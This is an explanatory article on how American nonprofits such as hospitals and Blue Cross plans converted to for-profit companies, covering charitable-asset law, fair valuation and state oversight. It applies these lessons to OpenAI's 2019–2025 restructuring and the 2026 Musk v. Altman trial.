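# Lessons from nonprofit-to-for-profit conversions for keeping AI developers on mission

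## How a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company

A nonprofit conversion is any transaction that moves a nonprofit corporation's business into a company that can pay profits to investors. Hundreds of American hospitals and health insurers have converted, most of them since the 1980s, and economists, lawyers and state officials have studied the results. The subject has drawn new attention because of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that aimed to make advanced artificial intelligence benefit humanity, and it now runs its business through a for-profit company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its rival Anthropic states a similar aim but has been a for-profit company from the start. The older conversions are the closest available evidence of what happens to a public purpose once investors have a claim on the business.

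### The ban on distributing profits

A nonprofit corporation may earn a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to owners or insiders. Economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint. Goddeeris and Weisbrod, in *Why Not For-Profit?*, describe it as setting no limit on profits but requiring the organisation to spend them only on its tax-exempt purpose. A nonprofit can charge its customers, borrow from banks and pay salaries, but it has no shareholders, so nobody holds a claim on the surplus that they could sell.

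In exchange, the public gives nonprofits substantial help. Most nonprofit hospitals pay no federal, state or local tax and can borrow through tax-exempt bonds, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997). Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. When a nonprofit converts, the ban on distribution ends, and the wealth that donors and taxpayers helped build could go to private owners unless someone prevents it.

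According to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the leading economic explanation for why anyone would found a business under such a rule is "contract failure", a theory the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980. Customers often cannot judge what they are buying. A student choosing a college, for example, can hardly check the teaching in advance, so an owner who keeps the savings has a reason to cut corners where students will not notice. Managers who cannot keep the savings have less reason to do so, which makes a nonprofit easier to trust. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) raises two difficulties for this theory. Nonprofit colleges persist even though university rankings now give students plenty of information, and most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can hardly assess a dentist's work. The post's alternative theory draws on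 management science and behavioural economics and attributes more of nonprofits' success to their declared purpose.

OpenAI's founding fits either theory. In *Introducing OpenAI*, its first public announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which matches Hansmann's argument. But Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, said in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) that OpenAI actually chose the nonprofit form to help it recruit. According to the story she relayed, OpenAI offered ten researchers salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

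### Why nonprofits leave the form

Converting organisations most often cite the need for capital as their reason. *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status* (Cutler and Horwitz, 2000) combines national data with case studies of hospitals in Wichita and Denver. A nonprofit hospital cannot sell shares. It can raise money from donors and tax-exempt bonds, but donations are limited and regulations restrict the bonds. During the 1990s, as insurers began to steer patients towards chosen networks of hospitals, many boards wanted to build or join one, and a for-profit chain could pay for acquisitions with its own stock.

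A nonprofit cannot offer stock options, and Consumer Reports' *Considering Causes* (2013) notes that this may handicap it in competing for managers. The lack of stock options also gives managers a personal motive to convert. HealthNet was a California health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides care through its own network. When it converted in 1992, thirty-three executives bought a fifth of the company for $1.5 million. By April 1996 their shares were worth roughly $315 million.

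Financial distress, or the fear of it, explains much of the timing of hospital conversions. In the mid-1980s Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped reimbursing hospitals for their costs and began to pay a fixed price per diagnosis. Hospital executives expected revenue to fall, and Cutler and Horwitz count 29 conversions in 1986. By 1988 the new system had proved less harmful than executives feared, and the pace dropped to eight or ten conversions a year. A second wave brought 44 in 1995. The typical converting hospital was small and financially weak.

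Some boards that were not in trouble sold because a buyer made an attractive offer. Former directors of Wesley Medical Center in Wichita told Cutler and Horwitz that they saw a choice between having a hospital and having a hospital plus cash. But a chain is unlikely to overpay, because it buys several hospitals a year, while most local directors sell one in their lives. Any gain to the community would then have to come from better management or from services that the new owner stops providing. Cutler and Horwitz found that selling boards paid surprisingly little attention to how the buyer would run the hospital.

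Changes in public policy also pushed organisations to give up nonprofit status. Federal loans and grants to nonprofit HMOs ended in 1983. According to Consumer Reports, the nonprofit share of HMOs fell from 82 percent in 1981 to 26 percent in 1998. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers lost their full federal tax exemption in 1986, and in June 1994 their national association began letting member plans become for-profit companies.

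None of this made conversion inevitable. Cutler and Horwitz count 330 hospital conversions between 1970 and 1995, about 7 percent of the country's nonprofit hospitals. Kaiser Permanente, the largest nonprofit HMO, considered converting but decided against it. The chief executive of its health plan said it had enough capital to compete as it was. A board's claim that it cannot raise enough money as a nonprofit therefore needs to be checked case by case.

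### Four routes

Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that, strictly speaking, a charity cannot become anything else. He describes "conversion" as a loose name for a sale in which the charity sells its assets at fair value and the proceeds remain charitable permanently. In some states, however, a hospital can convert by filing amended articles of incorporation. Federal law and most state laws still require that money from the sale of charitable assets continue to serve charitable purposes.

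The most common route for hospitals is a sale to a for-profit buyer. The charity sells its buildings, name and accounts for cash, pays its debts and gives the rest to a grant-making charity called the successor foundation. In 1985 the Hospital Corporation of America bought Wesley Medical Center, then the second-largest hospital in Kansas, for about $265 million. About $40 million paid off debt, about $200 million went to what is now the Kansas Health Foundation, and about $32 million went to a fund of the Methodist Church, which had founded the hospital.

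A nonprofit can also become a for-profit company without being sold to an outside buyer. It converts in place and gives all its new stock to a charitable or public body, which sells the stock to investors over time. Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield in New York did this in November 2002, under a state law passed for the purpose, and came under a new parent company, WellChoice. According to WellChoice's *Final Prospectus* (2002), a state fund received 95 percent of Empire's stock and a new charitable foundation received 5 percent. They exchanged this stock for WellChoice shares and offered about 16.7 million of those shares to the public at $25 each, or $417 million in all. The company received none of that money, and the state fund still held about three quarters of the stock afterwards.

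When a charity transfers its business to a for-profit subsidiary, the charity remains as the parent. OpenAI took this route in March 2019, announcing in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) a "capped-profit" partnership that would employ most of its staff and could give investors and employees a financial stake. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

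The remaining route is a joint venture, in which the charity contributes its assets to a company that it co-owns with a for-profit partner. In an example from GAO, the charity receives cash for 80 percent of its hospital's value and keeps a 20 percent share of the new business. In Denver in the mid-1990s, the nonprofit HealthONE, which had about $350 million of debt, formed a venture with the hospital chain Columbia/HCA. Each side held half the ownership and half the board seats, which gave HealthONE a veto, but Columbia/HCA ran the hospitals day to day. Columbia/HCA also received more of the income, because it had lent the money to clear the debt and leased another hospital to the venture. Cutler and Horwitz report that in 1996 the venture paid Columbia/HCA about $60 million in interest and $19 million in rent, which left $19 million of profit for the partners to split.

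The state attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf, whichever of these routes they take. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors over a bad bargain. Cutler and Horwitz observe that attorneys general are often the only government officials who enforce the legal restrictions, and that how strictly they do so varies greatly from state to state. The choice of route can decide whether a deal is allowed. In Michigan, Relias Media reported, the attorney general persuaded a judge to block Columbia/HCA from buying a half interest in a nonprofit hospital system. The judge held that a charity could not commit its assets to a for-profit partnership, although it could lawfully have sold them outright.

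### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion from donors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It received $137 million in cash, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 the organisation estimated that it would need about $10 billion, mainly for computing power, and it created the capped-profit subsidiary to raise the money. The subsidiary raised over $100 million, then another $1 billion from Microsoft. In October 2019 Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*).

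In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, then took him back after most of the employees threatened to leave. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control. Its for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose stated in its charter. Such a company can sell shares and pay dividends like any other for-profit company.

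Under the plan, this new company would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The company again argued that it needed capital, writing that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In an essay for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Chan Loui answered that the nonprofit's main activity was to oversee how OpenAI developed AI, so a rich foundation without that power would have abandoned its purpose. But OpenAI did face financial pressure. She noted that under the terms of a $40 billion funding round in April 2025, it might have to return $20 billion if it had not restructured by the end of the year.

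On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control. Its board made the decision after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the Group, worth about $130 billion at the time, and appoints all of the Group's directors. The attorneys general attached conditions to the restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Rob Bonta spoke of concessions on charitable assets and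 safety.

The structure survived a challenge in May 2026, when a jury rejected Musk's suit over the company's departure from its original form, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It may soon face another, because by June the company had filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The charity's wealth has grown to $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

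OpenAI converted in 2019, if conversion means moving the business into a company that can pay investors. The dispute in 2024 and 2025 was over whether to remove the cap on profits and end the charity's control. The cap was removed, but the charity kept control.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began as a for-profit company and never went through a conversion. It is now a public benefit corporation. No donors endowed it as a charity, so it holds no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

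### Money, conduct and control

*Conversion from Nonprofit to For-Profit Legal Status*, by Goddeeris and Weisbrod, describes two kinds of concern about conversions. Some observers doubt that a conversion can ever serve the public, because they think nonprofits and for-profits inevitably behave differently. Others worry less about the change itself than about its terms. Three questions about a conversion need separate answers: where the money went, whether the organisation's conduct changed, and who kept control.

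A good price does not show whether a charity will keep control of its business. The Wesley sale put a large sum in charitable hands but left the charity with no say over the hospital. The sum was larger at Empire, but the state legislature made the state the main beneficiary, which *The Common Law Power of the Legislature* (Horwitz and Fremont-Smith, 2005) identifies as one of the things that made the case unique. OpenAI's December 2024 plan promised to create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history but would have taken away the nonprofit's power over the business.

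Neither shows how the business behaves afterwards. HealthONE kept a veto over its partner's decisions in Denver, but that does not show how the hospitals treated their patients. Assessing that requires patient data, adjusted for how ill the patients were on arrival, which Cutler and Horwitz did not have.

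## Charitable assets: what a converting nonprofit owes, and who can make it pay

The public's claim on a converting nonprofit comes from the centuries-old law of charitable trusts, under which whatever a charity owns must go on serving its stated purpose. In the largest conversions, the parties have disputed whether the organisation was a charity at all, what it owned, who should receive the value, and who could take the matter to court.

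### From purpose to payment

Charitable assets are everything of value a charity holds, including money, buildings, patents, a trusted name and shares in a company. The law commits them to the purpose stated in the charity's founding documents, which Chan Loui calls a binding commitment to the public. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

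Because the assets have a purpose and no owner, the people who run the charity may not take them. They can draw reasonable salaries, but they cannot give themselves the business or buy it for less than it is worth. If the business moves into private hands, the charity must receive fair value for it, which is often hard to determine. The executives who negotiate the price often expect to work for the new company and hold its shares, as they did at HealthNet, which gives them an incentive to accept a low price.

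The charity must then spend what it receives on its old purpose or something close to it, a rule lawyers call cy pres. According to Chan Loui, a charity needs a court's permission to change the purpose of assets it already holds, and the attorney general must be a party to the case. The court can agree only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must reasonably approximate the old one. The money from a hospital sale could pay for clinics or medical research, for example, but probably not for an opera house.

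Whether a sale needs court permission depends largely on how broadly one reads the charity's purpose. If the purpose is to run a particular hospital, selling the hospital ends that purpose, and the court has to apply the test. If the purpose is to improve health in Wichita, the sale only changes the charity's methods and may not need permission, so a board that wants to sell has reason to prefer the broad reading.

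### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. The parent remained a nonprofit and kept 80 percent of WellPoint's shares. *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history, reports that a converting organisation normally had to contribute its full value to a charitable foundation. But the state's Department of Corporations at first ruled that Blue Cross owed nothing, because only its subsidiary had converted and California law had no provision for that case.

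Consumers Union, the advocacy group behind the magazine Consumer Reports, and the California Medical Association criticised the ruling. Critics said Blue Cross had exploited a loophole and pointed out that its executives also sat on WellPoint's board. In 1994 the department reversed itself. According to Consumer Reports (2013), the department determined that the transaction had failed to protect the charitable assets and opened negotiations.

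Blue Cross offered $100 million, to be paid over 20 years, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The conversion needed the approval of Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, and he refused the offer. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* quotes him calling it "in no way commensurate" with the value the company had built up as a charity.

In September 1994 Blue Cross proposed instead to transfer all its assets to a new foundation, while WellPoint would get the Blue Cross name and trademark. The main asset was 80 million WellPoint shares, worth $2.2 billion at their market price at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times. The first offer was therefore less than a twentieth of the value of the shares alone, even before discounting for the 20-year wait. Consumers Union approved of parts of the new plan but said it was still "very skeptical".

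The parties took until 1996 to settle the terms. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) described a proposal for two health charities with a combined endowment of about $3 billion. By then regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire stake in WellPoint to charitable purposes. WellPoint would pay every shareholder $10 a share in cash, or $800 million on 80 million shares. WellPoint's shareholders approved the deal that May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996), and the company also took over about 310,000 Blue Cross members.

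The money went to the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The Los Angeles Business Journal put their initial amounts at $900 million and $2.1 billion, which add up to the $3 billion reported in the press in 1996. Consumer Reports gives a total of over $3.2 billion. Changes in WellPoint's share price could explain the difference, since the foundations received part of the value in stock. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) reports that the regulator hired independent consultants to advise on the company's value and on how the foundations should be run.

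The public's share rose from nothing to $100 million to about $3 billion in three years, mainly because an official who could withhold approval chose to press for more, with critics supporting him. I find no sign in this history that a new statute caused the change. The official also had an unusual advantage because WellPoint's shares traded on the stock market, so anyone could check the offer against the share price.

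### Did the insurers belong to their subscribers?

Blue Cross of California eventually conceded that its assets were charitable. But after the national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans allowed for-profit members in 1994, some other plans argued that they had never been charities and so had nothing to set aside. By the time of Gray's (2003) overview, *In This Issue*, plans had converted in more than a dozen states.

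The most serious version of this argument is that an insurer's wealth comes from its customers. A mutual insurance company belongs to its policyholders. If a Blue Cross plan was in substance a mutual, its value should go to its subscribers when it converts, and a charitable foundation has no claim on it.

Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013) collects the historical evidence against this. It is an advocate's brief by a party to these disputes, but it relies heavily on a history that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association itself sponsored. The first plan began in Dallas in 1929, when Baylor University's hospital offered schoolteachers 21 days of care for $6 a year. An early brochure promised that the fees would pay for hospital care and "not for any personal profit". The American Hospital Association later drafted a model law that gave such plans "charitable and benevolent"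 status and exempted them from general insurance law. Texas passed its own version in 1939, which capped employees' pay at $6,000 a year and administrative costs at 15 percent of dues.

In 1939 C. Rufus Rorem, who led the hospital association's work on the plans, accepted that they were economically a form of insurance. But he classed them as a special type, different from both stock and mutual companies, which makes it harder to describe them as mutuals now.

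The evidence about start-up money is weaker than it looks because the sums were often small. Of 39 early plans in one survey, 22 started with capital from hospitals, six with money from a local charity fund or foundation, and three with money from civic leaders. Cleveland's plan, for example, began with a $7,500 grant from the city's welfare federation and later repaid it. Most of what the plans were worth by the 1990s must have come from decades of premiums.

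I doubt this helps the subscribers much. Patients also supply most of a nonprofit hospital's revenue, and they do not own the hospital. Ownership depends on the legal form under which an organisation collected the money and the promises it made at the time. The case for treating the assets as charitable is strong in Texas, where the statute was explicit, and would be weaker in a state with a less explicit law.

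### New York's claim on Empire

Even when everyone agrees that assets are charitable, someone has to decide who will hold them. In California, the money went to two foundations outside the state budget, although Governing magazine described the state as $3 billion richer. New York's legislature instead sent nearly all of Empire Blue Cross's stock to a state fund.

This is defensible because a charity like Empire exists for the public, and an elected legislature has a better claim to speak for the public than a foundation's board does. If the state spends the money on health care, the new use is also fairly close to the old one.

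But when a state spends $100 million on clinics, lawmakers can cut the health budget by the same amount and spend the savings elsewhere, so health care may gain little. If a foundation spent the money instead, the clinics would probably get $100 million more than they otherwise would. The arrangement also gave the state a financial interest in a conversion that it had to approve. Consumers Union challenged the law, but New York's highest court upheld it in 2005. Few other conversions have had a statute written for them, so the case is a poor guide to what a charity would owe without one.

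### Is control an asset?

Blue Cross of California's 80 percent stake gave it control of WellPoint and a claim on its profits. Regulators let it exchange both for an endowment. That makes sense if Blue Cross's purpose was to promote health in general, because a foundation with $3 billion can do that in many ways without running an insurer.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan relied on similar reasoning. The nonprofit would have given up control of the company in exchange for shares. As Chan Loui reconstructs OpenAI's position, this would have changed the charity's activities but not its purpose. She finds that plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main work was overseeing a particular company.

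If she is right, the cy pres test applies, and OpenAI would have had to show that its purpose had become impracticable. It could point to investors who would not fund the company while the nonprofit stayed in charge. Chan Loui answers that the charity's purpose was for AGI to benefit humanity, not for OpenAI to build it first. A charity that cannot raise enough money to be first can still develop the technology more slowly. OpenAI had said it would support another developer who was doing the job better. It had also told its early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", so their later impatience is a weak reason to remove the charity's power.

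The certificate's wording helps her less. It refers to "conducting and/or funding" AI research, and the passages she quotes do not mention control of a company. On a literal reading, a foundation that made grants for AI safety research would be acting within its purpose. Her case depends on combining that wording with how OpenAI described its structure from 2019 onwards, when it promised that the nonprofit would have full control.

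No court has decided whether OpenAI's nonprofit could sell its control of the company, because OpenAI dropped the plan. The disagreement is over whether that control was only a valuable asset, which the charity could sell at a fair price, or was how the charity did its work. In the second case, selling control would be closer to a hospital charity closing its only hospital.

### Who can sue

In the Blue Cross case, the corporations commissioner pressed the nonprofit to meet its charitable obligations, but the attorney general usually has to enforce them, because directors who approved a bad deal are unlikely to challenge it in court.

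California once allowed only the attorney general to enforce a charitable trust. That changed in 1964, when the California Supreme Court decided in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, could sue as well. The court recognised that an attorney general cannot practically police every charity alone, but it also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers traced this history in a ruling of 15 January 2026 in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

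Donors gained the right to sue more slowly. The second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, left them off its list of who could enforce a charitable trust in 1959. In 2005 a California court nevertheless let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation. The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery on the condition that it support basic research, and UCLA had taken the money without appointing a qualified person. The Restatement's third edition, in a volume published in 2012, includes donors who create a charitable trust among those who may enforce it.

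A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is an outright gift for the charity's general purposes. A donor's right is also narrower than the charity's own. OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing that the judge dismissed three claims Musk originally brought on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit because he had no standing to bring them.

The people a charity is supposed to help are usually in the worst position to sue it, because they need a special interest that sets them apart from everyone else. OpenAI's intended beneficiary is all of humanity, so it is hard to see who could qualify.

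### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the OpenAI companies in federal court, and he later added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor. His central claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology freely as open source. He said the defendants had broken both conditions and enriched themselves. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

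OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money had been given without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They said that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary himself, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

Musk first asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, writing that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up" (quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she offered an early trial on that question because she thought the possible harm to the public was serious enough to justify one.

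OpenAI then asked her to reject the main claims without a trial. She declined, citing evidence from 2017 in her order, which is on FindLaw. That September, Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit form three months later "then it was a lie".

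The order also shows that in 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the charity into the new for-profit company. Investors had to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got any of the residual profit. The restructuring broadly resembled the WellPoint transaction of 1993, in which the parent also stayed a nonprofit while the business moved into a subsidiary.

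Two of Judge Gonzalez Rogers's rulings could matter to other donors. Much of what Musk gave OpenAI went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity. The donor no longer owns the money in such an account but can recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had lost any right to sue by giving this way. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because accepting that argument would have made many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She also applied California's rules on standing, even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets are in California. Other courts need not follow these rulings, since they come from a trial judge.

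Shortly before the trial, Musk asked to drop most of his claims, and Fortune (2026) reported that two of the original 26 remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also went to trial. Musk wanted the defendants to pay as much as $134 billion to OpenAI's charity, though some reports put the figure at $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

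The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, which depended on the others.

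The finding depended on when Musk knew or should have known of the breach. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if that date fell before August 2021. Musk said he understood the full extent of the breach only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. But he also testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

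The deadline for suing is a particular problem when a conversion happens in stages. In 2019 the charity still controlled the business, and OpenAI was telling the public that the mission came before investors' returns. A donor who sued then would have struggled to show much harm. By the time the commercial side had plainly become the main business, the deadline had passed.

Whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust remains undecided. The jurors in Musk's lawsuit answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) also says the core claims were not decided. The verdict therefore does not show that the 2019 restructuring was lawful. The earlier decision to hold a trial does not show that it was unlawful either, because the judge had found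 only that the facts were in dispute. The jury's finding concerned Musk's own delay, so it did not decide what an attorney general could claim.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge suggested he would find this difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The appeal also faced a procedural obstacle, because the judge had set aside other parts of the case for later, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said after the verdict that he expected to ask her permission to appeal before those were resolved. As of May 2026, Musk had only said he intended to appeal, and no higher court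 had considered either the deadline or the charitable trust.

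## Fair value: the price paid and the foundations it created

Fair value is the price that a willing, informed and independent buyer would pay for what a charity gives up. Most charities have no traded shares, so there is no market price to look up. In the 1980s, regulators accepted prices for several nonprofit health plans that were a small fraction of what stock market investors paid for the same companies within two years.

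### How to value a charity's business

One method starts from what buyers have paid for similar businesses. Make It Right's *Estimating Blue Shield's Value*, a campaign document about the nonprofit insurer Blue Shield of California, used the $1.2 billion that Blue Shield had paid for another insurer, Care1st, to estimate that Blue Shield itself was worth at least $11 billion. A single sale is weak evidence, because the buyer may have overpaid or the two insurers may serve different customers. The campaign also had a reason to want a high number, because it was fighting a state ruling that exempted Blue Shield from the law on turning over sale proceeds to the public.

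An appraiser can instead forecast the business's profits and work out what they are worth today. A dollar due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars now, where r is the yearly return that investors demand. If profits grow forever at a steady rate g, they are worth next year's profit divided by (r − g). Small changes in the assumptions can change the value a lot. If next year's profit is $40 million, the business is worth $500 million with a required return of 12 percent and growth of 4 percent, but about $308 million with 15 percent and 2 percent, and neither pair of assumptions is obviously wrong.

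Open bidding leaves the forecast to bidders, who will lose money if they get it wrong. It needs several serious buyers, and a charity may have good reason to refuse the highest bidder if that bidder would damage its purpose. But even bids the board rejects are useful, because they show what the business would sell for.

Early regulators often used these methods poorly. A 1996 article in The American Prospect, by a co-director of Consumers Union's West Coast office, reports that some valuations counted only tangible property. Most of a health plan's value lies in its name, subscriber list and contracts with doctors and hospitals. Some valuations left out the trademark, which in effect gave it to the new company for free.

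A charity can also take shares in the new company instead of cash. The first valuation then matters less, because if it was too low, the charity gains along with the other owners when the price rises. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses an example to explain how such an offer can look generous to everyone. A business is worth $30 billion under a charity's control and $100 billion without it. A new company with no assets offers the charity 40 percent of its shares in exchange for the business. The charity gets $40 billion for something worth $30 billion, and the other shareholders get $60 billion for nothing.

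In that example the sale creates $70 billion of new value, and the charity receives only a seventh of it. Whether this is fair depends on whether one values the organisation as a nonprofit or as a profit-making business. The American Prospect article argues that an appraiser should value it as a profit-making business, since that is what the buyer gets. On that view the charity should receive close to $100 billion. A lone buyer would never pay so much, because it would gain nothing from the deal, but several competing buyers might come close.

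### When the managers are the buyers

The HealthNet conversion shows why insiders prefer a low figure. In 1991, 32 managers led by the chairman, Roger Greaves, proposed to take over the plan, which they valued at $108 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*, the managers would contribute $1.5 million of that themselves and HealthNet would pay the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* reported that a new charity would get $15 million at once and the remainder over 15 years, out of the plan's future earnings.

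Greaves expected to own 15 percent of the new company. Every $10 million off the price would have been worth about $1.5 million to him, because the company would have owed the charity $10 million less. Delayed payment also helped the managers. If the instalments were equal and carried no interest, and investors wanted a 10 percent return, the package was worth only about $62 million on the day of the sale.

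HealthNet had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the managers were offering about two and a half years' profit. Some caution was reasonable, because the plan had lost $60 million over 1987 and 1988 and a for-profit owner would have to pay tax. But even if tax had taken 40 percent of the profit, the price would have been little more than four years' after-tax profit.

The law allows insiders to buy, but Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M, explains in Bloomberg Law that both the price and the process must be fair, and that courts and tax officials often treat a fair process as evidence of a fair price. When directors are on both sides of the sale, people with no financial interest in it must negotiate for the charity. A charity that converts must also complete an Internal Revenue Service checklist on how it set the value and whether its insiders became owners. Insiders who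 underpay can face heavy federal taxes. These rules protect the charity only if the people negotiating for it are well informed and willing to refuse a bad deal.

### What the early health plans sold for

The American Prospect article gives four cases in which one can compare the price at conversion with the company's later market value. The last column is the later market value divided by the price at conversion.

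| Health plan | Value at conversion | Later market value | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 in 1984 | $45 million, less than a year later | 125 |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 in 1984 | $20 million in 1986 | 200 |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million in 1985 | $40 million in 1986 | 10 |
| Family Health Plan (FHP) | $38 million | $135 million, two years later | 3.6 |

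An advocate chose these cases, and the comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is in two ways. The later figures may include money from new investors, and they reflect growth that nobody could be sure of at the time. Together these could explain much of FHP's rise, but I do not think either can explain PacifiCare, whose value rose 125-fold in less than a year. California's attorney general and Consumers Union challenged FHP's price in court, but the conversion went through.

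HealthNet turned out differently because other buyers made offers. After the press reported the managers' plan, the hospital company Humana offered $225 million, more than twice the managers' $108 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Joins the Crowded Field Seeking Health Net* reports that an investment group and a life insurer also bid well above the managers' price. Blue Cross of California proposed a merger that would have kept both organisations nonprofit and involved no cash. HealthNet's board refused every outside offer, but it could no longer defend the managers' price. The final terms gave a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's equity.

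Estimates of how much the charity gained differ, mostly because they use asset values from different dates. Gary Yates and Thomas David, who ran the Wellness Foundation, wrote for Grantmakers In Health in 2000 that public scrutiny had tripled the original figure. The American Prospect article puts the gain at eight or nine times, based on the foundation's assets in 1996. The lower number better measures what scrutiny added at the time of the conversion. Most of the rest came from the rising price of the charity's shares, which it would not have owned without the scrutiny.

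An outside valuation alone had not protected the charity. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had followed the state regulator's own guidelines in producing the $108 million figure. Publicity, rival offers and a regulator willing to reconsider changed the price. In 1995 California passed a law, modelled on the Blue Cross of California settlement, that gave regulators a framework for reviewing conversions of nonprofit health plans. By 2000, Yates and David described regulation in the state as aggressive. Officials there had to check that the charity received fair market value and that no insider profited improperly.

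Other states moved more slowly. Virginia's Blue Cross plan won a law that let it convert in return for $175 million, a sum no independent appraiser had set. The state planned to use the money to fill a gap in its education budget. A 1995 change in Georgia's law let that state's plan argue successfully that it owed the public nothing. Governing later reported that states were cutting fewer "sweetheart deals" after national associations of attorneys general and insurance commissioners had drafted model laws, but it quoted a critic who doubted that the public was getting full value everywhere.

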